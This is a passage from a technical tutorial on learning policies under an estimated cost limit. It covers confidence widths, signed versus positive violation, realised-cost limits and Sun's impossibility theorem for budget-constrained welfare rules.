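# Learning policies under a cost constraint that must be estimated

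## Maximising reward under a cost limit that must be estimated

Constrained policy learning is the problem of finding a rule for action that earns as much reward as possible while keeping some cost, such as harm, spending or unfairness, below a limit. The rule is a policy, written π. It assigns to each situation an action, or a set of probabilities with which the learner picks among several actions. Every policy has an average reward r(π) and an average cost c(π), and a designer sets the limit τ, the largest average cost that a policy may have. The problem is then to

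maximise r(π) over the available policies π, subject to c(π) ≤ τ.

A policy is feasible if its true cost is at most τ. If the learner knew r and c, finding the feasible policy with the highest reward would be ordinary constrained optimisation. Here it knows τ but must estimate r and c from noisy feedback, such as whether a patient had a side effect or a customer cancelled. Because this feedback is finite, the learner can accept a policy that breaks the limit or reject the best policy that respects it.

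A small example recurs throughout. It has three policies and a cost limit of 0.10, and each round (one turn of acting and receiving feedback) produces a cost between 0 and 1.

| Policy | True reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The bold policy exceeds the cost limit. The other two stay within it, with the middle one exactly at the limit. The middle policy is the right choice because it has the higher reward of these two (0.70 against 0.50), but the learner doesn't know the values in this table.

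### Why set a limit at all

An alternative to a cost limit is to choose a penalty λ for each unit of cost and have the learner maximise r(π) − λc(π) with no constraint. OpenAI argued against this when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe learning. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

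In the running example, with a penalty weight of 1 on cost, the bold policy scores highest, at 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. With a weight of 3, the cautious policy scores highest, at 0.44. The middle policy wins only if the weight is between 2 and 2.5, and calculating that range requires the policies' rewards and costs, which nobody knows yet. A designer can set a cost limit of 0.10 without knowing them.

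The problem is worse if the middle policy's reward is 0.65 instead of 0.70. Of the three, it is still the best policy that respects the limit, but now no penalty coefficient selects it, because it beats the cautious policy only at coefficients below 1.875 and the bold one only at coefficients above 2.5. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this point about deep learning in general, where the trade-off between objective and constraint is rarely convex. Their simplest example is minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 (here π is the number) while keeping sin(x) below some level between 0 and 1. The solution lies between the two endpoints, but no coefficient reaches it, because every coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it by far more than necessary.

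They also point out that finding a suitable penalty coefficient can take many training runs. To train a neural network with half its parameters removed, a bisection search over coefficients needed seven full runs. In a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, they tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude and none hit the target, though they grant that a finer search might have found one that did. Finally, they argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because outsiders can check it and see when it is loosened, whereas a developer who lowers a penalty coefficient can pass the change off as routine tuning.

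A limit is not always the right tool. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is better suited to a soft preference or a quantity with no meaningful threshold. They also acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, and that penalties have the same weakness. A limit makes the requirement explicit, but it is still necessary to check whether a policy meets it.

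### Three settings

How the learner estimates the cost depends on where its data come from. In the simplest setting, the data are fixed and the learner chooses a policy once. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) studies a government that must decide who may join a health-insurance programme for people on low incomes. A policy is an eligibility rule, such as an income threshold that varies with the number of children in the household. The reward is the average health benefit, the cost is average spending, and the limit is the budget. Sun estimates both averages from a 2008 experiment in Oregon. Spending under a given rule is uncertain because some eligible people never enrol and those who do need very different amounts of care.

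The same mathematics applies to a fairness requirement. Sun's second example uses COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The rule follows COMPAS's predictions as closely as possible while limiting how much more often it wrongly labels black defendants high-risk than white ones. The cost is this difference in error rates, which must also be estimated because it depends on future reoffending.

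In a bandit problem, the learner makes one choice per round and gathers its own data. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, analyse the version in which each action yields a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and the learner knows the cost limit but not the average reward or cost of each action. For example, a drug may relieve a symptom but cause side effects, and an app's notifications may raise engagement but lead some users to opt out. Exploring incurs real costs, and Pacchiano and colleagues require the learner to respect the limit from the first round, so they assume it starts with one action it knows to be safe, such as a company's current strategy. The margin is the distance by which the safest available policy stays below the limit. It is 0.08 in the running example, and much of the later theory depends on its being positive.

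The richest setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy acts over a sequence of states and each action affects the immediate reward and cost as well as the chance of each next state. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment. In its model, a controller minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. A typical application is carrying as much traffic as possible on a telecommunications network while keeping the average delay below a bound. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in a survey of safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with safety requirements), describe this kind of criterion as prevalent. Current test suites still use it. *CRAX* (2026) pairs a reward with a separate cost, such as 1 whenever a simulated robot exceeds a speed limit, and lets the experimenter adjust the safety budget to make a task harder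 or easier.

### The occupancy measure and the linear program

In a Markov decision process, r(π) and c(π) are awkward functions of the policy. A change in what the learner does in one state alters how often it visits all the others. Altman's treatment removes the difficulty by changing the unknown. Instead of searching over action probabilities, one searches over the occupancy measure μ(s,a), the long-run fraction of time that the learner spends in state s taking action a. Let p(s | s′,a) be the probability of moving to state s after action a in state s′. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact version of the resulting problem. With a reward to maximise in place of their main cost, it reads:

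- maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), summing over all states and actions;
- subject to Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ τ;
- for every state s, Σₐ μ(s,a) = Σ μ(s′,a) p(s | s′,a), where the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a;
- μ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and all the μ(s,a) sum to 1.

The third line is a balance condition, which requires the learner to enter each state as often as it occupies it. It rules out any μ that no policy could produce, such as one that puts all the time in a state the learner always leaves at once. Every line is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The solution gives a policy that depends only on the current state. In state s, it takes action a with probability μ(s,a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in s.

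For tasks with fixed-length episodes, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write the same program with a separate occupancy measure for each step of the episode. They also explain why the usual method for unconstrained problems, working backwards from the end and choosing the best action in each state, fails here. Whether the learner can take a high-cost action in one state without exceeding the limit depends on how much cost it incurs in the others.

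The solution may require the learner to randomise. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Put in terms of costs, moving from left to right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and staying on the left has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost must not exceed 0. If the learner starts on the left three times out of four, always moving from left to right gives an average cost of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which breaks the limit. Never moving meets the limit but gives an average reward of only 0.25. Moving with probability one third gives an average cost of exactly 0 and an average reward of 0.50, twice that of the best deterministic policy within the limit. The best probability depends on the starting odds, so no single policy is best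 for all of them.

In bandit problems too, a mixture of actions can earn more within the cost limit than any single action. Tang, Jain and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the best mixture in *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget*. In the altered running example, where the middle policy earns 0.65, a learner that plays bold four times in nine and cautious the rest has an average cost of exactly 0.10 and an average reward of about 0.68. When the middle policy earns its original 0.70, no mixture beats it.

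With a single cost limit, the learner has to randomise in at most one state, and there between two actions. This is because a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed points, and a corner of this one has at most as many positive entries as there are states and cost limits combined. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so a single limit leaves at most one extra. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this result to problems with infinitely many states, where an optimal policy under M limits needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

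A fixed penalty λ also cannot make the learner randomise correctly. In the two-state example, moving from the left scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0. The learner always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At the correct value, λ = 1, every policy ties, so a learner that maximises the combined score has no reason to settle on a probability of one third. This bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, showed that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express the goals in a broader class of problems that includes constrained ones.

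Some designers will still refuse to randomise, because a policy that assigns health insurance at random is hard to defend. Sun considers only deterministic rules. Ruling out randomisation can reduce the reward and make a policy harder to compute. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a proof that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

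### Confidence widths

All of this takes the numbers in the program as known. A learner has to fill them in from data, and it needs a measure of how far off they may be. The confidence width w is the most by which an estimated cost can differ from the true cost, except with a small stated probability. The standard tool for computing it is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent observations lie between 0 and 1 and have true mean c, their average ĉ satisfies

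P(|ĉ − c| ≥ w) ≤ 2 exp(−2nw²).

The proof uses the fact that, for any s > 0, the probability that ĉ exceeds c by w or more is at most the expected value of exp(sn(ĉ − c)) divided by exp(snw). Each observation lies between 0 and 1, so it contributes a factor of at most exp(s²/8) to that expected value, and the probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snw). Setting s = 4w minimises this bound, giving exp(−2nw²). The same argument bounds the probability that ĉ falls below c by w or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

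The running example has three policies, and all three estimates should be right at once. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 6 exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

w = √(ln(120) / (2n)).

A hundred times more data therefore makes the width ten times smaller. The table shows each policy's interval from ĉ − w to ĉ + w, cut off at zero, assuming each estimate equals the true cost.

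| Observations per policy | w | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0 to 0.175 | 0 to 0.255 | 0.045 to 0.355 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0 to 0.069 | 0.051 to 0.149 | 0.151 to 0.249 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.035 | 0.085 to 0.115 | 0.185 to 0.215 |

With 100 observations per policy, the learner cannot tell whether any of the three policies meets the limit of 0.10, because all three intervals contain it. With 1,000, in this convenient case, it can conclude that the cautious policy meets the limit and the bold one exceeds it. But an estimate can be off by as much as w, so the learner can count on reaching a conclusion only once 2w is no larger than the distance d between the policy's true cost and the limit. That takes n ≥ 2 ln(120)/d² observations, or 958 for the bold policy and 1,497 for the cautious one.

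No amount of data can establish that the middle policy is feasible, because its d is zero. Whenever its interval is correct, it contains 0.10, so the learner cannot exclude a true cost slightly above the limit. A policy with a true cost of 0.101 would be infeasible, and with this method the learner would need about 9.6 million observations to be sure of detecting that. Sharper inequalities that use the low variance of rare events would shrink the intervals in the table, but the middle policy's true cost would still equal the limit. The same problem can arise with other numbers, because where higher reward tends to come with higher cost, the best feasible policy will usually be at or near the limit.

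The formula for the widths assumes that n is fixed in advance. A bandit learner chooses each sample based on earlier results, so it needs widths that hold in all rounds together. This makes them somewhat larger, typically by a logarithmic factor. In a Markov decision process, the learner must also estimate how often a policy will visit each state. Efroni and colleagues therefore account for uncertainty about c(π) with one width for the cost of each action in each state, which shrinks like 1/√n in the number of visits, and another for each transition probability.

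The learner must still act, and it can do so in three main ways. It can relax the limit by adding a slack that allows for estimation error and shrinks as data arrive, which keeps the middle policy available from the start. It can tighten the limit by subtracting an allowance for error, so that any policy it accepts is very probably feasible, though the middle policy may never qualify. Or it can penalise cost with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which it raises when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers when the cost falls below it.

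## What counts as breaking the limit

Whether these methods succeed depends on what counts as staying within the limit. So far the limit has applied to the average cost of a single policy. But a learner changes its policy as data arrive, and the cost in any one round is partly random. Here π_t is the policy the learner plays in round t, c(π_t) is that policy's average cost, and C_t is the realised cost, which is the cost that actually occurs in that round.

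Suppose each round of the running example treats one patient, and the cost is 1 if the patient is injured and 0 otherwise. The cautious policy then injures 2% of patients, the middle one 10% and the bold one 20%. The limit τ is still 0.10. The table lists four requirements from weakest to strongest, each with an example of what it permits but the next one forbids.

| The limit holds | Formula | What this permits |
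|---|---|---|
| On average over all rounds | (1/T) Σ c(π_t) ≤ τ | Bold in four rounds of every nine, cautious in the other five |
| In expectation in every round | c(π_t) ≤ τ for every t | Middle in every round, which injures one patient in ten |
| With high probability in every round | P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 0.95 for every t | Cautious in every round, which injures one patient in fifty |
| In every realised outcome | P(C_t ≤ τ) = 1 for every t | None of the three policies |

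The ordering has one gap, because a high-probability requirement doesn't cap how bad the rare outcomes are. A policy with a cost of 0.10 in 95% of rounds and 1 in the rest would satisfy it, even though its average cost is 0.145. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the permitted failure probability is δ, the average can exceed the limit by at most δ(1 − τ), so the excess is small when δ is small.

A limit on an expectation can also enforce a limit on a probability, if the designer chooses the cost with that in mind. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the standard argument in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of at least one injury in an episode is never more than the expected number of injuries, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 keeps the probability below 0.05 too. Keeping the probability below 0.05 does not guarantee the same for the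 expected number. A policy that causes ten injuries in one episode out of fifty, and none in the others, has an injury probability of 0.02 but an expected number of 0.2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two kinds of limit as related but not equivalent.

"With high probability" also has a different meaning from the one in the table. Pacchiano and colleagues require the expected cost of every action the learner takes to stay within the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability accounts for errors in the learner's estimates, not for chance in an individual patient's outcome, so a learner with perfect estimates could still give everyone the middle policy and injure one in ten.

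### Signed and positive violation

A learner that starts out ignorant may break the limit in some rounds, so theorists usually add up the violations and ask how fast the total grows. Efroni and colleagues define two such totals. For a single limit, they are

signed violation = Σ (c(π_t) − τ),

positive violation = Σ max(0, c(π_t) − τ),

where both sums run over rounds 1 to T. Other papers call them weak and strong, or soft and hard, violation. In the signed total, a round below the limit offsets a round above it, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. The positive total counts only the excesses. It is never smaller than the signed total, so a bound on positive violation is also a bound on signed violation, but not the other way round.

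The signed and positive violations can differ widely. In the running example, the cautious policy is 0.08 below the limit and the bold one is 0.10 above it. If the learner plays the cautious policy five times and the bold one four times, the signed violation is 5 × (−0.08) + 4 × 0.10 = 0, while the positive violation is 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. If it repeats this nine-round pattern until round 9,000, the signed violation is still zero, but the positive violation is 400. The positive violation grows in proportion to T, at about 0.044 per round, because the learner never gets any safer.

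Regret may not reveal the problem either, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible one, and this surplus offsets the reward lost in safe rounds. In the altered example, the middle policy earns 0.65 and the best feasible policy is a random mixture of bold and cautious. The nine-round rotation uses bold and cautious in the same proportions as that mixture, so it earns exactly as much, and its regret and signed violation are both zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a learner could in this way have a perfect record on both measures while being unsafe in every second episode. They also observed this kind of cancellation in simulations of a small, randomly generated problem, where a standard Lagrange multiplier method kept swinging back and forth across the limit even though its average error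 shrank.

A bound on positive violation rules this out. If the total positive violation after T rounds is at most B, then at most B/ε rounds can exceed the limit by ε or more, because each adds at least ε to the total. If B were 3√T, the learner could play the bold policy in at most 3,000 of the first 10,000 rounds (30%), but in at most 30,000 of the first million (3%). As long as B grows more slowly than T, the share of rounds that exceed the limit by ε or more must tend to zero. Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on positive violation for methods that solve a linear program in each episode, but only bounds on signed violation for methods based on Lagrange multipliers. Later algorithms have partly closed this gap.

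A learner can have a small positive violation and still break the limit in some rounds. Müller and colleagues note that a learner that knows nothing about the costs risks breaking the limit when it explores, because it can only find out that an action is unsafe by trying it.

The positive total also depends on what counts as a policy. In the rotation, the learner plays bold in fixed rounds and breaks the limit in each of them. If it instead drew a policy at random in every round, choosing bold with probability 4/9, the expected cost would be exactly 0.10 in every round and the positive violation would be zero. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) obtains a bound without cancellation this way, by replacing a rotation among policies with a random mixture of them. Little changes for patients, because about four in nine still receive the bold treatment.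 A designer who objects to the rotation because of the injuries should also object to the mixture, and needs a limit on each action or on the realised cost.

### When cancellation is acceptable

Cancellation is harmless if a saving in one round makes up for an excess in another, as it does with money. A health-insurance programme that overspends by a million dollars in March and underspends by a million in April has kept to its budget for the year. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, therefore describe signed violation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages.

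Injuries are different, because a patient hurt in one round gains nothing from the extra care another patient receives in the next. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that when a vehicle hits a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode does not undo the crash. A limit on the average harmfulness of a language model's answers also allows less harmful answers to some users to offset more harmful answers to others.

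Some cases fall in between. Pollution may be tolerable on average over a year but dangerous if it all comes in one week, and signed violation doesn't depend on timing. Efroni and colleagues' signed bounds hold at every point during learning, so the learner can't build up a large excess and offset it only at the end. But it can still stay below the limit first and exceed it later. A learner that played cautious for 5,000 rounds and then bold for 4,000 would never have a signed violation above zero, yet it would break the limit 4,000 times in a row.

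The same issue arises within a single round when the round is an episode with many steps, since a limit on the episode's total cost allows low-cost steps to offset a high-cost one. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a way to prevent this by assigning a cost of 1 to every step outside a set of safe states and actions, and setting the limit to zero. Costs are then never negative, so no step can offset the cost of another. For the same reason, the average, expected and every-outcome requirements in the table are equivalent when the limit is zero.

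A designer can also limit the average realised cost over all rounds. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study a learner that must either test each case or predict the result without testing. It tries to test as rarely as possible while keeping the share of wrong answers over all rounds below a limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Realised and expected cost can be far apart in a single round, but luck evens out over many rounds, so a limit on the average realised cost differs little from one on the average expected cost. After 10,000 rounds, the average realised cost exceeds the average expected cost by more than about 0.012 with a probability of at most 5%, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows the policy to change.

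### The final policy and conduct during learning

Many guarantees cover only the learner's final policy. For Lagrange multiplier methods, this is often a mixture, which draws one policy at random from all those played during training. The mixture's average cost is the average of those policies' costs, so it is feasible whenever the signed violation is zero or less. In the nine-round rotation, the mixture has an average cost of exactly 0.10 and meets the limit, although the learner broke the limit in 4/9 of its training rounds. Someone who draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it has a 4/9 chance of deploying the bold policy permanently, so the mixture has to be redrawn regularly to be of much use.

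Breaking the limit during training doesn't matter much in a simulator or on stored data, where mistakes hurt nobody, but it matters a great deal if the learner is treating patients or driving on roads. Wachi and colleagues list which methods have a proof of safety during training and which have one only for the final policy. Of the methods in their 2024 table that gather their own data under a limit on expected cumulative cost, several have a proof for the final policy, but only one has a proof for training too.

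Exploration can widen the gap. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policies that their algorithm returns from the ones it executes, which include random actions taken to learn how the environment works. The algorithm explores in episode k with probability k^(−p), where the designer chooses p. With p = 0, it explores in every episode, and the signed violation of the returned policies grows like √T, the best rate they obtain. But the bound on the violation that exploration adds to the executed policies grows like T^(1−p), which is proportional to T when p = 0. Their best compromise, p = 1/4, gives a bound of order T^(3/4) for the executed policies. This bound leaves out some of the steps that the algorithm needs to collect its data.

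### Limiting the realised cost

*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) argues that a limit on expected cost is too weak when an action changes the spread of the outcomes as well as their average. A higher dose of a drug may have less predictable side effects, and a faster robot may stray further from its path. The paper therefore requires P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in every round, where the designer chooses δ.

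In their model, the learner sees a description X_t of each patient and picks a dose α between 0 and 1. The realised cost is

C_t = g(α) × (m(X_t) + ξ_t),

where m(X_t) is the patient's expected cost at full dose and ξ_t is random noise. The function g is a dose-response curve that rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, so a higher dose magnifies the noise along with the expected cost. The noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are at least as rare as under a bell curve of a given width κ: the probability that ξ_t reaches x is at most exp(−x²/(2κ²)). The cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds τ/g(α) − m(X_t). Setting the bound on that probability equal to δ and rearranging gives a sufficient condition for a safe dose:

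g(α) × (m(X_t) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose m(X_t) = 0.10, κ = 0.05, τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.01. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose, and if the noise is symmetric, about half of such patients would then exceed the limit. The condition above, which doesn't assume the noise has a particular shape, allows only g(α) ≤ 0.40, or 40% of the full effect. Knowing that the noise was normal with standard deviation κ would raise this to 46%.

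The learner must also estimate m(X_t). It assumes that m(X_t) is a weighted sum of d patient characteristics, estimates the weights, and uses the highest value of m(X_t) consistent with the data. This introduces a separate error probability δ′, the chance that the estimates are off by more than their confidence widths. More data shrink those widths but not the noise term κ√(2 ln(1/δ)), so the dose stays well below the full one even when the estimated weights are exact.

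The learner must know the curve g, an upper bound on κ, and bounds on the size of the weights and patient characteristics. Unlike the learner in Pacchiano and colleagues' earlier work, it does not need to be told of a safe action, because a dose of zero is assumed to have a cost of zero. That is a strong assumption in medicine, since an untreated patient may get worse and the model does not include this as a cost.

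Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that, with high probability over the learner's estimates, every dose the learner gives meets the requirement and its regret grows no faster than d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best dose under the same limit on realised cost, so it does not include the reward lost by going from the full dose to 40%. The limit applies to each round separately, so δ = 0.01 permits about 100 excesses in 10,000 rounds. A designer who wanted a 99% chance of no excess in any of those rounds could replace δ with δ/10,000, which would lower the permitted effect in the example from 40% to 28%.

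In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments with ten different limits, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, against 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. The higher rates show how much the weaker requirement permits. They are not a fault in the other method, which was not designed to limit the realised cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested their algorithm's regret on NASA data about ageing batteries, with the current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth, so this test cannot show how the algorithm performs when costs are not linear. They leave a thorough study in clinical settings to future work.

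## Why an estimated limit sets feasibility against optimality

The learner can make two errors, accepting an infeasible policy and rejecting the best feasible one. In a paper on welfare programmes published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026, Sun proves that under three conditions no method can guarantee against both errors, however large the sample. The result concerns a single choice from fixed data, so the conflict does not come from exploration.

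### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A method takes n observations and returns a policy, written π̂. The observations come from a population with an unknown distribution D, which determines the reward and cost of every policy. The same policy can therefore be feasible under one distribution and infeasible under another. Sun defines two properties that a good method should have as n grows:

- asymptotic feasibility, which means that the probability of c(π̂) > τ tends to zero;
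- asymptotic welfare efficiency, which means that for any ε > 0 the probability of r(π̂) < r(π*) − ε tends to zero, where π* is the best feasible policy.

The first definition is stricter than the second. It allows no cost above the limit, which Sun describes as the most conservative way to express a budget, while the second allows the reward to fall short by a small ε. A method that earns more than π* by exceeding the limit still counts as welfare-efficient.

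Each property can hold pointwise, meaning that the probability of error tends to zero under each distribution taken separately, or uniformly, meaning that the largest probability of error over a class of distributions tends to zero. With a pointwise guarantee, bringing the error below 5% might take a thousand observations under one distribution and a billion under another, with no upper bound across the class. With a uniform guarantee, one sample size is enough for every distribution in the class. Since the distribution is unknown, a pointwise guarantee doesn't establish whether a given sample is large enough.

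A simple method for the running example has one kind of guarantee but not the other. Suppose each observed cost is 0 or 1, as with injuries. The learner treats a policy as feasible if its estimated cost is at most 0.10 plus a slack of n^(−1/3), and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those policies. If the middle policy's true cost is exactly 0.10, the learner accepts it with probability tending to one, because the sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), faster than the slack. If the true cost is any fixed amount above 0.10, the slack eventually falls below that amount and the learner rejects the policy. The method is therefore feasible and welfare-efficient pointwise, whatever the middle policy costs.

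It is not uniformly feasible, because at every sample size some costs above the limit go undetected. With a million observations the slack is 0.01, and the learner almost always accepts a middle policy with a cost of 0.105. With a billion observations it rejects that policy but would almost always accept one with a cost of 0.1005. Econometricians face the same problem elsewhere. *Uniformity and the delta method* (Kasy, 2015) gives conditions under which a standard large-sample approximation holds uniformly, and these conditions also help to find the cases where the pointwise version performs poorly.

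In 2018, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proved that uniform welfare efficiency is attainable without a cost limit. Their proof covers empirical welfare maximisation, the method that Sun extends, in which the policy with the highest estimated reward is chosen. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the chosen policy's reward is within 2e of the best, so small errors cause small losses under any distribution. This guarantee fails under a cost limit, because a tiny error in a cost estimate can cause an allowed policy to be classed as forbidden.

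### The impossibility theorem

Sun's theorem applies to any class of distributions that satisfies three premises, all of which refer to one distribution in the class, D₀. In the running example, D₀ gives the three policies their original rewards and costs.

1. Some policies cost exactly τ under D₀, and the class also contains a sequence of distributions Dₙ that approach D₀ as n grows. Under Dₙ, every one of those policies costs more than τ + C/√n, for some constant C > 0. But Dₙ is so close to D₀ that any event whose probability tends to zero under D₀ also has a probability tending to zero under Dₙ. Statisticians call this contiguity. It implies that no test based on n observations can tell the two apart with error rates that both vanish.
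2. The limit binds, meaning that the best feasible policy under D₀ costs exactly τ. In the running example, the middle policy costs exactly 0.10.
3. There is a gap in reward. Under D₀, any feasible policy with a cost other than τ earns less than the best one by more than some fixed ε. In the running example, the cautious policy earns 0.20 less than the middle one.

The proof shows that a method that works under D₀ must fail under Dₙ. If the method is feasible and welfare-efficient under D₀, then with probability tending to one it picks a feasible policy whose reward is within ε of the best. By the third premise, such a policy must cost exactly τ under D₀. The probability of picking a policy with any other cost under D₀ therefore tends to zero under D₀, and by contiguity also under Dₙ. But every policy that costs exactly τ under D₀ breaks the limit under Dₙ, so under Dₙ the method picks an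 infeasible policy with probability tending to one.

In the running example, suppose that only the middle policy's cost is in doubt, and that it is either 0.10 or 0.101. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the estimated cost is 0.003, three times the difference between the two values. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any method that picks the middle policy with 95% probability when its cost is 0.10 must pick it with at least about 90% probability when its cost is 0.101. With a million observations, this minimum probability falls to about 5%, but it is still about 90% for a cost of 0.1001.

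These violations are frequent but small. In the example, 10,000 observations give an excess of one injury per thousand patients, and a million give one per ten thousand. The theorem therefore depends on defining feasibility with zero tolerance. A designer who can accept an excess that shrinks as the sample grows can relax the limit slightly and have both feasibility and optimality in this weaker sense.

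### How often the premises hold

The first premise holds in most problems where the learner must estimate the cost. Sun derives it from two mild conditions. The distributions vary smoothly with some parameter, and a small change in that parameter changes every policy's cost at a rate bounded away from zero. A general rise in medical prices would have this effect on a health-insurance programme. The premise fails when the learner can check directly whether a policy meets the limit, as when a training course has 100 places and the organisers only need to count applicants.

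The second and third premises are each common but rarely occur together. If a government can set an income threshold to the nearest dollar and everyone covered benefits, it should raise the threshold until the budget runs out, so the limit binds. But lowering the threshold by a dollar sacrifices very little benefit, so there is no gap. With a short menu of policies there is usually a gap, but the best feasible policy would cost exactly the limit only by coincidence. The gap also closes if the learner can randomise, because mixing in a little of a safer policy brings the cost below the limit for a small loss of reward.

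The two premises both hold when the benefit rises over some range of policies while the cost stays flat at the limit. Sun's main example is an expansion that pays for itself because healthier or better-paid people pay more tax. Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser estimated in 2020 that 14 of 133 US programmes had a net cost of zero or less. This supports the premises only loosely, because a programme that saves money frees up budget and need not sit at the limit, and one with zero net cost is a problem only if the cost curve is flat exactly where the budget runs out. The case is strongest when the limit is current spending, since an expansion with zero net cost then lands exactly on the limit.

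With a finite sample, though, the difficulty arises even when a policy's cost is only close to the limit. A middle policy with a true cost of 0.099 satisfies the limit, and the simple method above would eventually settle on it. But with 10,000 observations, its cost is only a third of a standard error below the limit, so the learner can hardly distinguish it from a policy that costs 0.101. The exact premises describe what happens as the sample size goes to infinity, but in practice the difficulty affects any attractive policy within a few standard errors of the limit.

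### Comparing the raw estimate with the limit

The obvious method treats the estimates as the truth. The learner discards every policy whose estimated cost exceeds τ and picks the remaining policy with the highest estimated reward. Sun calls this the sample-analog rule and proves that, for some fixed distributions, neither error goes away as the sample grows.

Sun's proof uses a programme that not everyone eligible takes up. The policy makes everyone whose characteristic x is at most a threshold t eligible. Eligibility benefits everyone, and it costs 1 for each person who takes up the programme and 0 for anyone who doesn't. Nobody with x in a certain range takes it up, but some people on either side of the range do. The policy's cost is therefore the same for every threshold in that range, and Sun sets the budget equal to that cost. The best threshold is the top of the range, because extending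 eligibility across it adds benefit at no cost. It is slightly odd that people who never enrol benefit from being eligible, but the argument is the same for people whose treatment pays for itself.

For example, suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the flat range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and 25% of people outside that range take up the programme. Any threshold in the range then costs 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, which is also the limit. If each eligible person gains one unit, the best threshold is 0.6, with a reward of 0.60.

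In a sample of 10,000, the estimated cost of these thresholds has a standard error of 0.003 and is about equally likely to be above or below the limit of 0.10. If the estimate is 0.097, the learner raises the threshold to about 0.612, where the estimated cost reaches 0.10 but the true cost is about 0.103. If the estimate is 0.103, the learner rejects every threshold in the flat range, because nobody in the range takes up the programme and so all these thresholds have the same estimated cost. It lowers the threshold to about 0.388 instead. Everyone in the range then loses eligibility, and the reward drops from 0.60 to about 0.39.

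As n grows, the probability that the method exceeds the budget tends to one half, and otherwise it loses a fixed amount of reward. The overspending shrinks with the standard error, and Sun proves more generally that the probability of exceeding the limit by any fixed amount tends to zero. But the loss of reward never falls below 0.20, the total benefit to people in the flat range. Sun regards this loss as the more serious problem.

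### Tightening in proportion to the standard error

Sun's first remedy secures feasibility. The learner accepts a policy only if its estimated cost is below the limit by a certain multiple of its standard error:

ĉ(π) ≤ τ − q σ̂(π)/√n,

where σ̂(π)/√n is the standard error of the estimated cost and q is a positive number that depends on the permitted error probability α. Among the policies that pass, the learner picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Policies with noisier cost estimates face more tightening, and for every policy the tightening shrinks like 1/√n.

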